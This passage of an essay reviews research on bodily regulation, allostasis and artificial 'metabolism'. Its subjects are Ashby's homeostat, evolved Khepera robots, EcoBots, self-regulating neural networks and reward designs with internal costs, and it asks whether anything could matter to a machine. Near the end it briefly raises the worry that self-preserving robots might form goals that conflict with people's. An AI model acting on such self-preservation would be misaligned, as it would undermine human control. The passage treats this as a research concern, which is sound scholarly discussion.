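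Seth and Sterling mean different things by "allostasis". For Seth it is the process of achieving homeostasis, which includes any behaviour that changes outside conditions to the body's benefit. Someone who eats because their blood sugar has already fallen is acting allostatically in Seth's sense but not in Sterling's. The same is true of the agent that sets out for food at 5 units and dies on the way.

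Seth admitted in 2015 that the experiments gave only circumstantial support even to the basic theory, and less to his extensions of it. His account also gives weaker grounds for insisting on a living body. He traces it to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who described systems that keep "essential variables" such as blood pressure within limits. When ordinary feedback fails, a second process changes the system's settings until it is stable again. Ashby built a machine that did this, the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a metal needle in a trough of water. If the needles drifted from the centre, the machine changed its own electrical connections at random until the needles returned. The homeostat regulated itself on two levels without being alive. But the needles were "essential" only because Ashby had decided they were, and Froese and Ziemke would object to exactly that.

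Fuchs objects for a different reason. He thinks the whole organism feels, not the brain alone, and that theories of this kind put feeling in the wrong place. Seth describes predictive processing as "shamelessly model-based and representational". Fuchs replies that body and brain affect each other in a continuous loop, and that nothing in the loop could stand for the body while the body is absent. He thinks Damasio contradicts himself by describing images of the body in the brain while also calling the body's signals "extensions of the flesh".

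This is plausible for a feeling such as fatigue, which lasts as long as the bodily state it belongs to. It is harder to defend for allostasis, which Fuchs also accepts. The agent that leaves at 7 units is responding to a shortage that doesn't exist yet, so something in it has to stand in for that shortage. Fuchs says the whole body is a system of expectations, but an expectation of hunger is still about a state the body isn't in.

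### What the experiments support

Physiological experiments connect bodily regulation with cognition. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews findings from humans and other primates. Reaction times and learning from rewards vary with when events occur in the heartbeat cycle. The brain's responses to heartbeats also contribute to decisions about what a person prefers.

The findings on preference are more relevant to Ziemke's argument than those on reaction time, because preferring one thing to another is a way of valuing it. A heartbeat could change someone's reaction time simply by briefly disturbing the nervous system, without having anything to do with what matters to them. Seth cites related evidence that people's intuitive decisions depend on how accurately they sense their own bodies. This fits Damasio's view that bodily reactions to possible outcomes guide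 such decisions, and gives some support to the upper levels of Ziemke and Lowe's scheme.

These experiments show that bodily regulation shapes cognition in animals, including their decisions, but they don't show that all cognition requires it. Testing whether it does directly would mean removing an animal's bodily regulation and seeing whether it could still think, but the animal would die. Every subject in the experiments was alive and regulating itself, so there was no comparison group without regulation.

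People who accept the physiology draw different conclusions from it. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, agrees with Ziemke that an organism's surroundings have meaning for it because it has to stay alive, but he thinks that machines might need only processes that are functionally similar to biological ones. Candia-Rivera defines interoception by function. A measurement of the strain on a robot's motors would count as interoception if it helped to regulate the whole system and shape its decisions, but not if the robot merely recorded it. He also says that such a system would have no real concern for its own existence, so his definition allows interoception without the concern that Ziemke wanted from the living body.

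How much "functionally similar" requires depends on how finely the functions are described. Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022), in *Mind the matter*, use a distinction from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. If learning and perceiving are described coarsely, a robot can do both. In a finer description, what organisms do is very different, because their cells process information and carry out metabolism together, and very small-scale events affect both. Harrison and colleagues think this finer detail matters to cognition. They also think life is a kind of organisation that doesn't have to be made of carbon compounds, so even a demanding standard of similarity wouldn't rule out an artificial mind. The heartbeat studies can't settle how much of the detail is necessary, because they measure people's choices and response times, which a much coarser copy of a person might reproduce.

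## Robot models and machines without metabolism

Researchers can add something like bodily regulation to a robot and see what changes, whereas they can't take it away from a living animal. At the University of Skövde in Sweden, Ziemke, Alberto Montebelli and Robert Lowe gave a simulated robot one bodily variable, its energy level, and studied how it affected the robot's behavior.

### An energy level that selects behaviour

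Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke, in *Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*, describe two experiments with a simulated Khepera, the same kind of small wheeled robot as in the cricket study. The robot moves around a square arena with two identical lights. An invisible charging area lies under one of them, chosen at random for each run. The robot's light and distance sensors feed a neural network with a single layer of connections, which drives the wheels. Because this purely reactive controller stores nothing, the same inputs always produce the same output.

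One input is the robot's energy level. It falls steadily from full to empty unless the robot enters the charging area, which refills it at once. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network's connections over many generations, favouring robots that kept their energy above zero.

The evolved robots did well, as expected on such an easy task. The researchers then tested the best one with its energy level held fixed throughout each run, doing ten runs at each of 50 levels. Between 0 and 0.4 (full is 1), the robot mostly drove in large loops from one light to the other. Between 0.7 and 1, it mostly circled a single light, and at intermediate levels it mostly combined the two behaviors. At exactly 0.7, it settled into one local pattern in seven runs, another local pattern in two and a mixed pattern in one. With only ten runs per level, the overall trend is much firmer evidence than the split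 at any one level.

The energy level therefore selects the robot's behaviour, although no part of the controller has the job of choosing. It also works as a simple memory. If a full charge lasts T time steps, then t steps after the last recharge the level is

E = 1 − t/T

A level of 0.4 means that 60% of that time has passed since the robot last found the charging area. A robot that has just recharged is better off staying near the same light, while one whose energy has been falling for a long time is probably at the wrong light and should try the other. The network can't remember where the robot recharged, but the energy level makes it behave to some extent as if it could. Montebelli and colleagues attribute this to a difference in time scale, since energy changes about ten times more slowly than the robot senses and moves.

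That explanation makes the experiment weaker evidence for the importance of the body. The researchers acknowledge that a slow process inside the nervous system might have the same effect. They reply that the difference in time scales matters more than whether the slow process is neural. This is reasonable, but it means the body is only one possible source of such a process. The robot's survival also did not depend on its energy. When the researchers held its energy level at zero, it kept driving between the lights.

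In the second experiment, the lights either shone steadily or flickered, going dark every third time step. The hidden area recharged the robot in steady light but drained it when the lights flickered, much as a berry might be nourishing when ripe and poisonous when unripe. The researchers kept the network from the first experiment and added several small networks that competed to predict the next sensor readings. One came to predict best in steady light and another in flickering light. Whenever the flickering-light network was predicting best, a false energy level replaced the real one. The evolutionary algorithm had to find only the rate at which the false level fell.

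If the false energy level falls fast enough, the robot soon sets off on large loops, as it does when its energy is low. These robots approached the charging light when it was steady and left promptly when it flickered. Robots with only the original network, which the researchers evolved again for the new task, used a cruder solution. They constantly looped around both lights and swung slightly wider during flicker, which kept them out of the hidden area. A random search was enough to find a good rate for the false energy level, whereas evolving the whole network again was much harder. Montebelli and colleagues describe these results without giving figures.

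They generalise the design as the "bodily-anticipation hypothesis". When an animal foresees danger, the prediction disturbs its body as if the danger had already arrived, and the body's existing reactions then determine what it does. Their example is a caveman who is picking berries when a dinosaur appears. He has never seen one, but his body reacts as if the dinosaur were already attacking, and that reaction is already linked to running away. He only has to adjust a few bodily variables, whereas learning a new response would mean adjusting many neural connections.

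The experiment shows that such a mechanism can work, but the researchers designed much of the solution themselves. They chose to let flicker override the energy level and to make its rate of fall the number to adjust, and they accept this as a reasonable criticism. The anticipation is also modest. The small networks predict only one time step ahead, and the robot benefits from recognising which kind of light it is in. It can leave before its real energy runs low, as an allostatic system would, but it does not estimate how much energy it will need.

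### From a number to a need

Ziemke and his colleagues also tried to make the energy variable more like a real metabolism, an approach they were calling "metabolic robotics" by 2013. In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010) simulated a robot powered by microbial fuel cells, like the EcoBot-II that Froese and Ziemke had discussed. The robot had to manage two resources in a three-dimensional world. Two workable strategies evolved, with regular cycles of activity that the researchers compared to motivations. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, a later review, reports that the robots also evolved to turn and tilt their cameras in a simple form of anticipation.

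When Lowe and colleagues then altered the simulated metabolism, the robots became worse at anticipating, even when the new metabolism was much less restrictive. They took this to support the view that grounding a robot's motivation in its energy supply is critical to adaptivity and cognition. The result shows that the robots' behaviour had become closely fitted to one metabolism. But evolved controllers often do worse when conditions change, and a robot that had evolved with a particular set of wheels might also do worse with better ones.

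Engineers have built physical robots that run on these cells. According to the review *Microbial fuel cells*, EcoBot-I had no batteries or solar cells. Its microbes fed on glucose, and it stored the electricity they produced until it had enough to move towards a light. Its successor EcoBot-II could also report the temperature by radio. People still had to feed both robots or replace their chemicals. EcoBot-III was the first that could take in food, digest it and get rid of the waste by itself.

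EcoBot-III stops without food, so it has a physical need that the simulated robots lacked. But *Research Trends and Future Perspectives in Marine Biomimicking Robotics* describes fuel cells of this kind as far from equivalent to an organism's metabolism, because they aren't spread throughout the robot's structure. Every living cell in an animal uses food to maintain itself, whereas in an EcoBot only the microbes do, and the wheels and wires just use the current.

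The simulated Khepera meets neither of Froese and Ziemke's two requirements, constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. It looks adaptive because it changes what it does as its energy falls, but the researchers chose the limits it stays within. It lacks constitutive autonomy because nothing it does keeps it in existence.

A physical need alone doesn't make a system adaptive. A car needs petrol but does nothing to get it. A robot that monitored its real energy supply and looked for food before running out would be closer to adaptive, because it would stop working if it found none. It would still lack constitutive autonomy as long as its parts came from a workshop and stayed intact without power.

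A body that produces itself would have constitutive autonomy but not necessarily adaptivity, as Bourgine and Stewart's model cell shows.

*Robot Metabolism* (2024) argues that robots' minds are changing quickly while their bodies remain closed systems, and proposes robots that can grow by taking in material from their surroundings and from other robots. These robots would consist of a few kinds of simple module. This gives a robot some control over what it is made of, which no EcoBot has. But joining finished modules together is different from making them. Sims makes the same distinction between self-replicating robots, which assemble copies of themselves from supplied parts, and organisms, which synthesise their own parts. He adds that a machine that doesn't wear out has no need to produce itself, so building a self-producing robot may have to start with materials that decay.

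### Can an artificial body be organismic?

In 2003 Ziemke left open the possibility that artificial systems could have organismic embodiment. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues, 2021) revised his list of six notions of embodiment and extended the organismic notion to artificial systems. Under its definition, a system qualifies if it maintains its organisation and its boundary through processes that produce the system itself, whatever it is made of. The paper relies on work by Varela and by Froese and Ziemke.

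They reserved organismic embodiment for physical systems, however, because only physical forces pose a real threat to a system's organisation. They put simulated bodies in simulated worlds in a new category and allowed them to be organismoid. The simulated Khepera therefore could not qualify as organismic, however detailed its metabolism became. A physical robot could qualify, but hardly anyone in their field has explored the idea. Of the 36 conference papers on computational creativity that they examined closely, four involved organismic embodiment, and three of those were about humans.

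Froese himself has since looked for a way around the difficulty. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, acknowledge that building agents that physically produce themselves has proved hard. They favour an alternative that Di Paolo proposed, in which the self-sustaining thing is a pattern of behaviour, such as a habit, rather than a body. Someone who walks every evening becomes more likely to walk the next evening, and the habit fades if they stop. A robot could in principle have a network of such patterns, each helping to sustain the others, and events could then be good or bad for that way of life.

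This proposal can explain why people care about things that don't affect their survival, which is an advantage over grounding everything in metabolism. But a robot that loses a habit still survives, so it is less clear that the loss is bad for the robot itself. Kiverstein and colleagues want to model these patterns with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how systems stay within their expected states. The theory also applies to swinging pendulums, so they add the condition that an agent must select actions by their expected consequences. They say these models have yet to be built.

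### Machines with something to lose

Ziemke and Lowe's layered scheme draws on Antonio Damasio's ranking of bodily regulation. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019), Damasio and Kingson Man object that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that regulate their own internal states to preserve themselves, and suggest that such machines might acquire an equivalent of feeling. The paper sets out a design but reports no experiments.

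The design uses soft robotics, the construction of robots from flexible materials. According to Sims, softness might matter because a dent in a soft skin carries information about both the object pressing on it and the condition of the skin, and a slow return to shape can be a sign of damage. He contrasts this with an imaginary robot that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten, so its classifications have no bearing on what happens to its own body.

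An experiment followed three years later, using a neural network rather than a robot. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained the network to recognise handwritten digits that could also change its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes with each new example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.005 and the network classifies an image as a 7. It tests itself at 0.005 and at 0.0055 on images it has seen recently. If the higher rate gives better accuracy, the network "ingests" the digit and adopts that rate. Otherwise it rejects the digit and keeps the rate at 0.005. This test might happen once every hundred images.

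Man and colleagues made the task harder by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every image of a 0 counted as a 9. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or about one every hundred images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate drifted at random, became erratic. The results held for both digits and pictures of clothing, but they did not compare their method with standard techniques that adjust the learning rate automatically.

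They attribute the benefit to vulnerability, arguing that a network that misreads a digit will also mispredict how the digit affects it. Their published pseudocode doesn't support this, because the change in learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, not the digit in the image. A network that mistakes a 7 for a 1 tries a lower rate and gets exactly that rate if it accepts the change. The mistake can make it try a change in the wrong direction, but the change still has the effect the network predicted. The benefit may therefore come from testing each change before adopting it. The random network in the experiment did no testing, so a fairer comparison would be with a network that tries random changes and keeps those that pass the same test.

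The experiment still goes further than Parisi's robot, because the learning rate affects how well the network works, whereas "thirst" is only a label on an input signal. Man and colleagues make a similar point against earlier homeostatic models, whose designers chose arbitrary values to keep within bounds. But Man and colleagues also chose which digits raise the learning rate, and a network that learns badly doesn't disintegrate. It has no constitutive autonomy and no limit to its survival that it could approach.

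### Two proposals from 2026

The review by Candia-Rivera also contains a detailed design for machines. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Candia-Rivera subtracts a cost for letting internal variables, such as temperature or strain on the motors, leave their preferred range:

total reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

The number λ determines how much the machine's condition counts. Suppose one action brings a task reward of 10 and an internal penalty of 8, while a gentler one brings a reward of 5 and a penalty of 1. With λ = 1 the totals are 2 and 4, so the agent chooses the gentler action. With λ = 0.5 they are 6 and 4.5, so it chooses the more damaging one. Because a large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, the design also includes a layer that puts stability first regardless of the reward. Another part predicts threats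 to the internal variables and makes the agent more cautious before they occur, which gives it an allostatic element that the simulated Khepera lacked.

Candia-Rivera proposes experiments but doesn't report any. Researchers would disturb an agent, for instance by suddenly increasing the load on its motors, and measure how quickly it recovered. They would also remove parts of the design one at a time and in pairs, to see whether the full design outperformed every smaller combination. These would be good tests of whether internal regulation makes machines more robust. They couldn't show that anything mattered to the machine, and Candia-Rivera doesn't claim they could. In Froese and Ziemke's terms, λ and the preferred ranges are like a thermostat's setting, because someone else chooses them for the machine.

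In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) focus more on the order in which a machine learns. They use "world model" to mean a representation of the hidden state of the surroundings and how actions change it. Many current robots begin with a language model, to which engineers add vision and movement. Children learn in the reverse order. They handle things that break before they learn the word "fragile", so they can connect the word to what they have already experienced.

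This is close to Harnad's idea of grounding, with more emphasis on action. But Pezzulo and colleagues also include the regulation of the body, through which an animal senses whether an outcome is good or bad for it. A robot could learn from experience how hard it can grip a cup, and so have a well-grounded concept of fragility, even if it made no difference to the robot whether the cup broke. Their paper draws on experiments with animals and people and offers no new test on machines. They say that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that passive training may have no fundamental limit.

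### Performance, concern and attribution

That caution applies to Ziemke's argument too. The argument concerns whether anything matters to a machine, and no direct prediction about the machine's performance follows from it. A system with no stake in its own existence may write, plan or recognise dogs better than any animal, so success would not by itself show that a machine cares about the outcome. Failure would not show that it doesn't care, since an organism can be bad at almost everything and still have something to lose. Someone who thinks that good enough performance *is* understanding will reject this separation, but that disagreement is about what understanding is, and higher test scores won't settle it.

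If a machine did acquire goals of its own, they might conflict with people's goals. Man and colleagues raise this worry about robots that seek to preserve themselves. Man and Damasio had considered giving such robots more feelings as a remedy, so that they could understand the interests of others. Relying on this remedy is odd, because nobody has yet shown that a robot has feelings.

Ziemke has also studied how readily people describe robots as if they had minds. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Sam Thellman, Annika Silvervarg and Ziemke showed 90 people pictures and descriptions of actions by either a person or a humanoid robot. The participants judged the person's and the robot's actions much the same way, including how intentional they were.

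Such a study measures attribution, which is a fact about the observers. It can help engineers design robots whose behaviour people can predict, because it shows which robots people treat as having intentions. But it can't show that a robot has intentions, just as people's indifference to bacteria doesn't show that nothing is good or bad for a bacterium. Attribution also has practical risks, and Candia-Rivera cites research showing that describing machines in human terms can lead people to trust them more than their reliability justifies. Somebody watching the simulated Khepera leave one light for the other might say that it was hungry. This description would help them predict where the robot would go next, but the robot would have kept driving even with no energy.
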